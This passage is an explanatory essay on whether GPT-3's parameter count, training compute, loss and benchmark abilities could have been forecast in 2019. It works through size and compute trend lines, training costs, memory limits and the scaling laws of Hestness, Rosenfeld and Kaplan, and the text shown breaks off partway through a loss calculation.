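# Could GPT-3's Capabilities Have Been Forecast in 2019?

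## What would a forecast of GPT-3 have had to predict?

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI published on 28 May 2020. It was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced fifteen months earlier, and it could translate, answer trivia questions or add numbers after a user typed in a few worked examples. Few researchers had predicted this. A forecaster in 2019 could have used trends in model size, curves of error against scale, test scores and surveys of experts. People still use these tools to guess what unreleased models will be able to do, so GPT-3 is a useful case for testing them.

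### Language models and how people measure them

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. After "The cat sat on the", a good model puts a lot of probability on "mat" and very little on "of". It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The line y = ax + b has two parameters, a and b, while GPT-3 has 175 billion. A model's size usually means its number of parameters.

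Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 10^15 operations a second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. A rule of thumb is that training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) multiplies 6 by GPT-3's 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens to get 3.14 × 10^23 operations, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

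Loss measures how badly a model predicts. The penalty on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the loss is the average penalty, in units called nats. If the next token was "mat" and the model gave it a probability of one quarter, the penalty is 1.39 nats; at one half it is 0.69. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and is easier to picture. A loss of 1.39 nats is a perplexity of 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

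A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. LAMBADA, for example, consists of passages missing their last word, and a model's score is the share of those words it predicts correctly. In 2019 the normal way to do well on a benchmark was fine-tuning, which means further training a model on thousands of labelled examples of that one task. The alternative is to leave the model's parameters unchanged and present the task in the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, such as "Translate into French: cheese". A one-shot prompt also shows one solved case ("dog: chien"), and a few-shot prompt shows several, typically 10 to 100 in GPT-3's tests. When a model picks up a task from the prompt alone, researchers call it in-context learning.

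### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained the model on 40 GB of text from 8 million web pages, selecting pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts that earned at least three points from other users. The accompanying technical paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* by Radford, Wu and colleagues, also described three smaller versions, so forecasters could fit a trend to scores at four model sizes. The paper reported that performance rose with size in a "log-linear fashion", meaning that multiplying the size by a given factor added about the same number of points each time. It also said that GPT-2's zero-shot performance was, for practical purposes, "still far from use-able".

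GPT-3 came out with seven smaller siblings, and every one of the eight models trained on 300 billion tokens.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 February 2019 | 28 May 2020 |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Sizes trained | 4, from 117 million | 8, from 125 million |
| Layers | 48 | 96 |
| Context (longest text it can take in) | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Training text | 40 GB of web pages | 570 GB of filtered web pages, plus GPT-2's dataset (extended), books and Wikipedia |
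| Training compute | tens of petaflop/s-days | 3,640 petaflop/s-days |

GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 in size, data and context length, but its design changed little. Both are transformers, a type of neural network from 2017 in which each token can draw on the tokens before it through a mechanism called attention. Brown and colleagues changed GPT-2's architecture only by limiting attention to nearby tokens in alternating layers, which saves computation. OpenAI researchers had already described that technique in 2019. The training goal was still to predict the next token. A missed forecast of GPT-3 therefore can't be defended with the common excuse that somebody invented something in the meantime.

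Prompting with examples, the method behind GPT-3's most surprising results, had also been published by February 2019, though it worked poorly then. Radford and colleagues got GPT-2 to translate by showing it pairs of English and French sentences, then an English sentence on its own. They got it to summarize articles by adding "TL;DR:" at the end, and the summaries scored 6.4 points worse without that hint. They called both methods zero-shot because the parameters did not change, but the translation test was few-shot by the GPT-3 paper's definitions.

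### Four different forecasts

"GPT-3's capabilities" bundles together at least four things that somebody might have forecast:

- its size: that someone would build a language model of about 175 billion parameters by mid-2020
- its loss
- its scores on benchmarks that already existed
- its unmeasured abilities, the things it could do that nobody was testing for in 2019

They form a chain of sorts, but a loose one, and getting one link right does not secure the next.

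A model's size depends on money, hardware and a few managers' willingness to take risks, so a forecaster could predict it correctly while knowing little about what the model would do. *A postmortem of my predictions about GPT-3 from 21 March 2019*, for example, scores a forecast that a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI, made five weeks after GPT-2's announcement. The commenter correctly predicted a GPT-3 in 2020 with between 100 billion and a trillion parameters, but also expected it to make pictures from text and text from pictures, and GPT-3 handles only text. On training compute, the commenter had written "No idea". Another participant replied that the forecast relied too heavily on one route, and that it would have been better to predict outcomes that many routes lead to, such as "models with >100b parameters".

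Predicting GPT-3's size would not have been enough to predict its loss, because a loss curve that has fallen steadily may flatten. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who followed the field closely, admits in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that he had expected something nearer 100 billion parameters, which was a small miss. But he had also thought, based on the large models of 2019 and early 2020, that the curves were starting to flatten, so that going much beyond 100 billion would be hard to justify. Brown and colleagues found instead that the trend in loss continued over two further orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations.

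A forecast of loss also has to specify the test text, because loss depends on that text and how it is split into tokens. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were also trained on different mixtures of text. Most of the language-modelling test sets in the GPT-2 paper were no longer valid tests for GPT-3 because its training data included them. The main exception was the Penn Treebank, which predates the modern web.

The link between loss and benchmark scores is even looser. Loss is an average over every token in a huge body of text, while a benchmark measures performance on a small fraction of it. Suppose one token in ten thousand is the answer to a sum, and a larger model gives the right answer a probability of 80% where a smaller one gave it 1%. The loss on those tokens drops by 4.4 nats, but the average loss drops by only 0.0004. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues,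 2020) found that doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, which at a loss of 2.5 nats is 0.12, almost three hundred times as much. A model could therefore go from failing at sums to doing them competently, and the loss curve would look the same. Kaplan and colleagues recognized this difficulty before GPT-3 was released, comparing loss to the growth of an economy, which can be smooth without revealing the particular technologies behind it.

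Two years later, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) compared the problem to forecasting the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a given day. The paper argued that lower loss goes with better average performance across many tasks, but that performance on a single task can still jump. In its best-known example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, while the largest model got it right 80% of the time. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) put it more strongly, describing a laboratory that pays for a larger model as "buying a mystery box".

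Some of this unpredictability may come from having too few models to look at. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that with five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a smooth but steep curve can look like a jump, and that several supposed jumps turn into ordinary S-shaped curves once more models fill the gaps. GPT-3's own series has such a gap at the end. Its sizes grow by a factor of three or less at each step until the last, which goes from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, a factor of more than thirteen, so any change within that range looks sudden. This finding would have been less help in 2019, because the GPT-2 paper offered only four models. The question was still open in 2024, when the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* described aggregate performance as partly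 predictable from scale but left it unclear whether anyone can predict far ahead when a specific ability will appear.

Unmeasured abilities are the hardest to forecast, because without past scores there is no curve to extend. Brown and colleagues wrote new tests for GPT-3, including arithmetic, unscrambling words and using an invented noun in a sentence. The GPT-2 paper has no scores for these. Designers can also only test for abilities they think of. Ganguli and colleagues point out that whole areas of competence can stay unknown until somebody types the right input. Their example is *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game running on a fine-tuned GPT-3, which players learned to steer onto any subject they liked. In Branwen's view, the standard benchmark scores gave no reason to expect the jokes and stories that GPT-3 wrote.

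A weak forecast was possible even here. Radford and colleagues wrote that many tasks remained on which nobody had evaluated their models, and that GPT-2 was surely no better than random on many practical ones. A reader who believed in the log-linear trend could have concluded that a much larger model would become good at some of them. But the reader could not have used the trend to predict which ones, and that is what anyone worried about a dangerous ability most needs to know.

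### Who knew what, and when

A hindcast is a forecast of a past event made only from information available before it. For GPT-3 the sensible cut-off is 31 December 2019. It leaves five months before publication, and it falls just ahead of the paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which is so nearly a recipe for GPT-3 that including it would change the question. The main test therefore uses only what an outsider could have read by that date:

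- 2017: Joel Hestness and colleagues measure how error falls as datasets and models grow. Radford and colleagues later cite this work and find similar trends in their own, noisier results.
- 14 February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2, with scores at four sizes. In the announcement OpenAI states that it expects performance "to increase further with more compute and data".
- 21 March 2019: the LessWrong commenter makes the forecast of a GPT-3 with at least 100 billion parameters.
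- Second half of 2019: Nvidia reports a language model of 8 billion parameters and Google one of 11 billion. Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues publish a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and of the dataset.

What came out between January and May 2020 is a separate category. A forecaster with these items had an easier job:

- January 2020: Kaplan and colleagues publish power laws linking loss to parameters, data and compute.
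- February 2020: Microsoft presents a model of 17 billion parameters. On the 17th, *MIT Technology Review* reports that OpenAI has a secret project to train a system on images, text and other data with massive computing resources.

The last category is what people inside OpenAI knew. The dates here are poor, because most of the evidence is the list of contributions at the end of the GPT-3 paper:

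- In 2019: the main results on scaling. Kaplan and colleagues mention in a footnote that they had completed their work when the Rosenfeld paper appeared, and that paper is from 2019. OpenAI staff thus had the curves in hand before the cut-off, and the public did not.
- Undated, early in the project: Brown and colleagues credit Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with having "initially predicted" that a giant language model would show continued gains. They credit Alec Radford with first showing that few-shot learning occurs in language models, and Ilya Sutskever with early advocacy of scaling.
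- By February 2020: the secret project, which OpenAI had announced at a company meeting that interns could not attend.

The contributions list deserves some caution because its writers already knew how things had turned out, and it does not record how confident anyone was or what numbers they wrote down. The magazine report was accurate, as far as anyone outside can tell, but it would have misled a forecaster about GPT-3, which did not use images. A participant in the LessWrong thread thought the multimodal system was a parallel project.

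To keep an error in one of the four forecasts from carrying over to the others, the forecaster gets GPT-3's true size, 175 billion parameters, before predicting its loss and benchmark scores. Otherwise, someone who guessed 20 billion parameters would get the loss wrong even if their loss curve was accurate.

### The trouble with hindsight

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen recalls that the initial consensus was that GPT-3 was a disappointment, an enormous expense for moderate gains on benchmarks. By Branwen's account, half a year later, after people had spent months playing with it, researchers were saying that they had predicted the result all along and that it followed from simple extrapolation. Branwen is a partisan of scaling and enjoys telling the story, so the details may be a little exaggerated, but the general pattern is familiar from any field in which people look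 back at forecasts.

Extrapolating is indeed easy once it is clear what to extrapolate. In 2019 it was not, and the choices made a large difference.

A forecaster would have had to choose which models to count and which test scores to extrapolate. The series that leads neatly up to GPT-3 includes only models that use all their parameters on every token. Researchers had already built mixture-of-experts models, which use a small fraction of their parameters at a time, with 100 billion parameters. Someone who plotted total parameters would therefore have found the record near GPT-3's level years in advance. As for test scores, Brown and colleagues prompted GPT-3 without fine-tuning it. Fine-tuned models held nearly all the records, so their scores were the obvious ones to extrapolate. A forecaster who used prompted scores instead would have started from results that looked weak compared with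 the state of the art.

How predictable GPT-3 looks in a hindcast also depends on which task is chosen. GPT-3 became good at adding two-digit numbers, but it stayed near chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and did little better at the hardest tests of whether one sentence implies another. A hindcast of addition makes forecasters in 2019 look blind, but if the task is sentence comparison, someone who bet in 2019 that scale would not solve it looks shrewd.

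The LessWrong forecast raises the same problem, but with people's guesses instead of curves. It is easy to find now because it was close. Nobody looks for the guesses of 5 billion parameters, or of 50 trillion, and without them we can't tell whether the commenter had insight or luck. The remedy in both cases is the tedious work of running every extrapolation that a reasonable person might have tried in 2019, including those that miss, and judging the method by the whole spread of answers.

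## Could the size of GPT-3 have been predicted?

At the end of 2019, a forecaster who extrapolated the growth in language model size since 2018 would have come within a factor of about two of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Other equally reasonable extrapolations would have been off by a factor of ten, and one based on the best-known trend of the period, OpenAI's own trend in training compute, would have been off by a factor of almost 300.

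### Trends in parameters

Brown and colleagues present GPT-3 as the next step in a series of ever larger transformers. Five of these were public before 2020: OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2, Google's BERT-Large and T5, and Nvidia's Megatron-LM. GPT had 117 million parameters in June 2018 and T5 had 11 billion in October 2019. That is a 94-fold increase in sixteen months, or a doubling every 2.4 months. GPT-3 came out seven months after T5, so the same rate gives:

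11 billion × 94^(7/16) ≈ 11 billion × 7.3 ≈ 80 billion

GPT-3 was 2.2 times larger than this. The error looks smaller when measured in time, because the line reaches 175 billion parameters in August 2020, less than three months after GPT-3 appeared.

The answer hardly changes if the forecaster uses the five models differently. A line fitted through all of them gives 85 billion parameters, with a 95% prediction interval of roughly 40 to 180 billion, which just includes GPT-3. The forecaster might also drop T5, since it uses only half of its parameters on any given token. The line from GPT to Megatron-LM then gives 81 billion.

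The forecast changes a lot if the series starts before GPT. Each forecast in the table comes from drawing a line from that row's model to T5 and extending it by seven months.

| First model in the series | Date | Parameters | Forecast for May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (an older design) | February 2016 | about 1 billion | 16 billion |
| Original transformer | June 2017 | 213 million | 30 billion |
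| GPT | June 2018 | 117 million | 80 billion |
| BERT-Large | October 2018 | 340 million | 84 billion |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 63 billion |
| Megatron-LM | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | 79 billion |

GPT was small for its time, smaller than the original transformer of a year before, so a series that starts with it climbs steeply. GPT-2 set a size record, but it was only modestly larger than the billion-parameter network of 2016. A forecaster could defend leaving that network out because transformers train more efficiently and had replaced it, but one who wanted a longer history would have included it and forecast 16 billion parameters. The Megatron-LM row looks accurate only by accident. It rests on two models dated a month apart, and dating Megatron-LM to August, when Nvidia announced it, cuts the forecast to 30 billion.

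Extrapolating from OpenAI's own two models gives the closest estimate of all. GPT-2 was thirteen times larger than GPT and came out eight months later. Growth at that monthly rate would reach about 180 billion parameters in May 2020. But a forecaster could as easily have assumed thirteenfold growth with each version rather than every eight months, which would have given GPT-3 19 billion parameters.

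Waiting for more data would have made the forecast less accurate. In February 2020, after the cut-off for the main test, Microsoft presented a model with 17 billion parameters, half the 34 billion that the line from GPT to T5 gives for that month. Redrawing the line from GPT to Microsoft's model would have lowered the forecast for May, when GPT-3 appeared, from 80 billion to 36 billion.

GPT-3 was thus a jump as well as a continuation. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, found that GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model, and that their dataset of 71 language models contains only about four jumps of that size. The only other one after 2010 was Word2Vec, which is a set of word representations and hardly a language model in the same sense. They found that before 2018 the size of machine learning models in general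 had doubled only about every 39 months. A forecaster who relied on that long history rather than on two years of rapid growth would have expected a record of 12 or 13 billion parameters in May 2020.

### Trends in compute

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The chart ran from AlexNet, an image classifier that used about 0.006 petaflop/s-days, to AlphaGo Zero, the program with which DeepMind mastered the board game Go in October 2017. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, put AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. May 2020 is 31 months later, so the trend gives:

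1,860 × 2^(31/3.4) ≈ 1,860 × 560 ≈ 1 million petaflop/s-days

GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the forecast is about 280 times too high. Starting from AlexNet in September 2012 instead gives about 780,000 petaflop/s-days, which is still more than 200 times too high. Errors in the data don't explain the gap either, since OpenAI aimed to get each estimate right within a factor of two or three. The trend passes GPT-3's level in early 2018, before the chart was public.

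Some writers have nevertheless said that GPT-3 fit this trend. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* states that the trend "held steady" because GPT-3 used thousands of petaflop/s-days in 2020. But AlphaGo Zero had already used nearly two thousand in 2017. On these figures, the record doubled once in 31 months, while the trend implied nine doublings. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) cite a calculation by Alex Lyzhov that puts the increase even lower, at 1.5 times.

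Record compute was a poor guide to GPT-3 mainly because the largest training runs were in another field. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's *AI and Compute* describes how these runs moved from image classification to games before a new architecture took over. AlphaGo Zero used an enormous amount of compute because it made its own training data by playing millions of games against itself. Language models used far less. OpenAI estimated that training the original transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, some 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero. Language models could therefore grow very quickly for years without appearing on a chart of record training runs.

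AlphaGo Zero was also an unusual system to end a trend on, because DeepMind had used far more compute on Go than other laboratories were using on anything. When Sevilla and colleagues repeated the analysis with many more systems, they separated out a group of very large, expensive models that began in late 2015. Compute doubled about every ten months in that group and about every six months in ordinary models. They are not confident in the division, and their data ran to 2022, so nobody could have used their result in 2019. But extending even the slower rate from AlphaGo Zero gives about 16,000 petaflop/s-days, more than four times what GPT-3 used.

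A trend based only on language models gives a much better forecast. Brown and colleagues calculate that training took 6.2 petaflop/s-days for BERT-Large and 382 for T5, a 62-fold increase in a year. At that rate, seven more months would bring the figure to about 4,200. Starting the trend from the original transformer instead of BERT-Large gives about 3,100. GPT-3 took 3,640, which is between the two estimates. The figures for BERT-Large and T5 were published with GPT-3, but an outsider could have calculated them in 2019 from published model sizes and token counts, using the method in OpenAI's appendix. However, each trend is based on only two models, so the close agreement must be partly luck.

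A forecast of compute also leaves the number of parameters uncertain, because a laboratory can use the same compute to train a larger model or to train on more text. Under the rule of six operations per parameter per token, 4,200 petaflop/s-days is enough to train a model of about 240 billion parameters on the 250 billion tokens used to train BERT-Large, or about 60 billion parameters on the trillion tokens used for T5.

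### Money

*The Colliding Exponentials of AI* puts the cost of training GPT-3 at $4.6 million, based on the price of renting Nvidia V100 chips in the cloud. Other estimates were as high as $12 million. These figures cover the final run and leave out salaries and failed experiments. At the lower estimate's rate, the million petaflop/s-days implied by the 3.4-month trend would have cost about $1.3 billion.

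People expected this problem, but not so soon. Carey argued in July 2018 that the trend would become unaffordable within 3.5 to 10 years, assuming that a private company might spend up to $20 billion on one experiment and the US government up to $200 billion. He presented these as upper limits and noted that growth could stop earlier. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional hearing that he expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing hardware technology. The record stalled when runs cost millions of dollars, which developers could still afford.

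GPT-3's actual price was not a large obstacle. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero, a system for playing board games, had cost its developer about $10 million including preliminary experiments. In July 2019 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and that the two would build computing systems together. A $4.6 million training run would take less than half a percent of that sum. Brown and colleagues later confirmed that they had trained GPT-3 on a cluster Microsoft provided. An outsider could not have known how OpenAI would spend the money, but after the announcement it was hard to argue that OpenAI could not afford to train a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2.

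### Fitting the model onto the machines

Training GPT-3 took more than money, because a model of this size does not fit on one chip. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) explains that the usual training method needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Four of these hold the parameter and the adjustment that training is about to make to it, and the other twelve hold a more precise copy of the parameter and running averages of past adjustments. GPT-2 therefore needed at least 24 GB, most of the memory on a 32 GB chip. By the same formula, GPT-3 needs 2,800 GB, or at least 88 such chips.

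Engineers had published several ways around this by October 2019. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *GPipe*, divided a network into groups of layers and put each group on a different chip. They could fit a transformer of 83.9 billion parameters across 128 of Google's chips, although the largest one they reported training for translation had 6 billion. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, instead split the calculations inside each layer, and trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model on 512 chips at a sustained 15.1 petaflops. At that speed GPT-3's training would take 241 days, or two months on four times as many chips, if training didn't slow down as the model grew.

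Training did slow down when Rajbhandari and colleagues used Nvidia's method to spread a model of 40 billion parameters over more than one server. The chips ran at less than 5% of their peak speed because the connections between servers are much slower than those inside them. To avoid this, they stopped keeping a full copy of the running averages on every chip. They could then run models of up to 100 billion parameters, though they did so only long enough to measure speed. They estimated that a system of 1,024 chips "which already exists" could train a model of 80 to 100 billion parameters in a few weeks, whereas a model of a trillion parameters would take at least 140 days and probably much longer.

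This was the best public evidence in 2019 that something like GPT-3 was feasible, and it came from Microsoft three months after its investment in OpenAI. It also pointed to nearly the same size as the trend from GPT to T5. The estimate of a few weeks was optimistic for a model like GPT-3, because at the speed that Shoeybi and colleagues measured, 1,024 chips would need four months to do 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, though a four-month project is still feasible.

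The engineering may also explain why model size jumped with GPT-3. Villalobos and colleagues noticed that few later models had between 20 and 70 billion parameters. One of their explanations is that about 20 billion is the most that fits on a single server during training. A laboratory that wants to go further first needs new software that is difficult to build, and after that it has little reason to stop at 30 billion. They were confident that this threshold exists but not that it caused the gap, since the practitioners they wrote to had not named it as a major factor. If they are right, a sensible forecast in 2019 would have had two peaks, one below 20 billion parameters and one around 100 billion or more, instead of following a smooth trend line.

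All of this shows that somebody could have built GPT-3. Whether anyone chose to build it depended on how much they expected to gain from scale, which researchers disputed in 2019, and on the loss they expected it to reach.

### A guess from March 2019

The LessWrong user avturchin forecast a GPT-3 with 100 billion to a trillion parameters before most of this evidence was available, including Megatron-LM, T5 and Microsoft's investment. The user did not explain the figure, but extending the growth from GPT to GPT-2 through 2020 gives a similar range, from 50 billion parameters in January to 1.7 trillion in December. The forecast's range is wide, and on a logarithmic scale about half of it lies above 300 billion, but even its lower end was 67 times the size of GPT-2.

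The user's other guesses were mixed. They expected 400 GB of training text, which is close to the 570 GB of filtered web pages, plus some smaller collections, that OpenAI used. They wrongly thought that OpenAI would keep the model secret until 2021 and that other companies might release open versions first. They also expected the model to translate and to convert between text and pictures at 70% of human performance, which is hard to score because they did not name a test.

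Gwern Branwen replied to avturchin's 2020 postmortem that the forecast relied too heavily on one route. This criticism applies to the forecast of abilities, which depended on which project OpenAI finished first, but not to the forecast of size, because a model with or without images could have had more than 100 billion parameters.

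## Could its error at predicting text have been predicted?

A forecaster who knew how much compute GPT-3 would use and had read one paper from January 2020 could have predicted its loss to within about 2%. Forecasts from the papers public at the end of 2019 ranged much more widely, from slightly too low to a figure that implied no progress since GPT-2. Nearly all of these forecasts extend a power-law curve.

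### Power laws

In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Suppose a program that labels photographs gets 8% of them wrong after training on 100 examples, 4% after 400 and 2% after 1,600. Each fourfold increase in data halves the error. If n is the number of examples, the formula is:

error = 0.8 × n^(−0.5)

On ordinary axes this curve drops steeply and then flattens. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

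log(error) = log(0.8) − 0.5 × log(n)

This is the equation of a straight line with slope −0.5. On log-log axes, where equal distances represent equal factors, the line falls by the same distance for every fourfold increase along the horizontal axis, so anyone can extend it with a ruler.

Extending the line with a ruler gives too low an error if the error has a floor. Suppose 1% of the photographs carry the wrong label, so no program can get its error below 1%. The three errors become 9%, 5% and 3%, which still lie almost on a straight line. Extending that line to 160,000 examples gives an error of about 0.5%, but the true figure is 1.2%. The error at predicting text has a floor too, because even a perfect reader often can't tell which word comes next. A forecaster in 2019 therefore needed to know how steep the line was and whether it would bend before it reached GPT-3's scale.

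### The learning curves of 2017

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, measured how error falls as training data increases in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The work used about 50 years of processor time. For each task, they divided a large training set into portions, each about twice the size of the one before, so that the largest was hundreds of times the size of the smallest. For each portion, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on a fixed set of test examples, then plotted that error against the amount of data.

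The results were power laws in every task, but with very different slopes:

| Task | Exponent | Fall in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 19% |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% |
| Speech recognition | −0.30 | 50% |
| Image classification | −0.31 | 51% |

Theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, and nobody could explain why the measured ones were so much closer to zero. The exponents for language were the closest to zero. With an exponent of −0.066, halving the loss takes about 36,000 times as much text.

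Hestness and colleagues divided a learning curve into three regions. In the first, the model has too little data to do better than guessing. Their image classifiers needed about 25 pictures of each kind of object to get past this region. The second is the power-law region, and the third is the region of irreducible error, where the curve flattens. They had seen the third region only in toy problems and not in any of their real tasks, so they could not say where it began for language.

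They also found that a better design moved the line down without making it steeper. Their word models were LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, and recurrent highway networks, a quite different design. Both gave lines with nearly the same slope. Doubling the number of layers in an LSTM made it 1.5% worse at every data size, and changing the training algorithm of the character models lowered their loss by about 5%, again with hardly any effect on the slope. If this held generally, a forecaster could ignore future inventions and extend the line. But the language experiments did not include a transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3.

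The study's largest language models at first had higher error than the trend predicted, as if error were nearing its minimum. Retuning the training settings brought most of them back to the trend line or just above it, so readers should have been slow to conclude that improvement had reached a plateau.

### Extending those curves to GPT-3

In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) projected how much data and how many parameters a model would need to get near the estimated lowest possible error at predicting English text. The aim was to work out what hardware the field would need. The projection was 77 billion words and 23.8 billion parameters for a word model, or 3.4 trillion characters and 146 billion parameters for a character model. The character model would be nearly as large as GPT-3, and the projection was public before GPT-3 was. The paper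 did not predict that anyone would build such a model, since it estimated that one chip would take 84 years to go through the data once for the word model and 9,600 years for the character model.

Their published curve for words is:

loss per word = 13.0 × (number of words)^(−0.066)

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 214 billion words at 1.4 tokens per word, the ratio in OpenAI's web text. The formula then gives an error of 2.32 nats per word, or 1.66 per token. The line that Brown and colleagues later fitted to GPT-3's results gives 1.73 per token, so the forecast is 4% too low.

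The curve for characters is much less accurate. Extended to the same amount of text, it gives about 0.75 bits per character, or roughly 2.2 nats per token, which is nearly 30% too high. A forecaster had no strong reason to prefer one curve to the other, since GPT-3's tokens are longer than characters and shorter than words.

The word curve's close match is also partly luck. Hestness and colleagues had measured the curve on at most 40% of a dataset of under a billion words, so reaching GPT-3 meant extending it about 700-fold. They had made prediction easier by keeping only the 10,000 most common words in the vocabulary and harder by using networks that were out of date by 2019, and these two effects happened to roughly cancel.

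Existing estimates of the lowest possible loss on English were another reason to doubt that the loss would keep falling. Hestness and colleagues chose 2.48 nats per word and 0.70 bits per character as their targets because these were close to the estimates, so a reader who trusted the estimates would have expected the curve to flatten at about that level. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token converts to about 2.4 nats per word and 0.58 bits per character, below both targets. The conversions are rough and the texts differ, but GPT-3's loss evidently did not level off where the old estimates suggested it might.

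### A formula for size and data together

The 2017 curves assumed that somebody had already found the best model size for each amount of data. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, removed that assumption with a formula that takes both quantities. For a model with m parameters and a dataset of n words, its core is:

error ≈ a × n^(−α) + b × m^(−β) + c

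The first term is the error due to limited data, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the error due to limited model size, and it shrinks as the model grows. The last term, c, is the error that remains even with unlimited data and an unlimited model. The formula explains why the error levels off if a laboratory keeps enlarging a model without adding data. The second term shrinks toward zero, but the first stays the same. A further adjustment keeps the formula from predicting errors worse than guessing when the model or dataset is tiny.

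Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this on six image datasets and three text datasets. For each text dataset, they trained models of seven sizes on six amounts of data, 42 combinations, and chose six numbers that made the formula fit best. To test extrapolation, they fitted the formula only to small runs, with at most a sixteenth of the largest model's parameters and an eighth of the data, and used it to predict the error of larger ones. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 100 million words, the predictions were off by 0.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7%. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, they were off by 4.5% on average. The method failed when the small runs did little better than guessing, because those runs held little information about the slope.

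This was the best public evidence in 2019 that researchers could predict a large model's loss from small ones, but the large model in this case had only 41 million parameters. GPT-3 had over 4,000 times as many and was trained on about 2,000 times as much text.

At that distance the prediction depends almost entirely on c, and the fitted values of c were far too high. In the WikiText-103 fit, the loss can never drop below about 3.2 nats per word, or 2.3 per token, however large the model. For the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, the floor is 3.8 nats per word, a perplexity of 45. GPT-2, which was not trained on the Penn Treebank, had already reached a perplexity of 35.8 on it in February 2019, seven months before the formula appeared. Runs on 900,000 words or fewer evidently could not show where the floor was. Rosenfeld and colleagues did not claim that such runs could, and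 they described the formula as a good approximation, not the true law. Still, although the formula had an excellent record, a reader who plugged in GPT-3's size would have got a badly wrong answer.

### The laws from inside OpenAI

In January 2020, after the cut-off for the main test, Kaplan and colleagues published the study that came closest to GPT-3. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on an enlarged version of GPT-2's web text. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Their parameter counts exclude those that only store the vocabulary and word positions, because the trend was cleaner without them.

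They found three power laws, each for a case in which one resource is scarce and the others are plentiful:

- parameters: loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, for N parameters and training until the model stops improving
- data: loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095, for D tokens and a large model
- compute: loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, for C petaflop/s-days spent in the most efficient way

Each large constant is the value at which its formula would give a loss of exactly 1 nat. These constants depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents matter more because they determine how quickly the loss falls. For instance, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or about 0.89, a fall of 11%.

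The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. This supported the idea that a forecaster could ignore details of design, though only among transformers. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, which matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but did worse on later ones. Their exponent for data, which sets the slope of the line, was 0.095, while Hestness and colleagues had found 0.066 for words. The two studies also used different text and tokens, so the comparison is not exact, but it weakens the claim that the line's height can change while its slope stays the same.

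The most useful law was the one for compute, because it described how best to use a given amount of it. Researchers usually trained a model until it had nearly stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that researchers could reach the same loss with 65% less compute if they trained a model 2.7 times larger and stopped while its loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

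### Testing the laws on GPT-3

GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The compute law therefore gives:

(3.1 × 10^8 / 3,640)^0.050 ≈ 85,000^0.050 ≈ 1.76 nats per token

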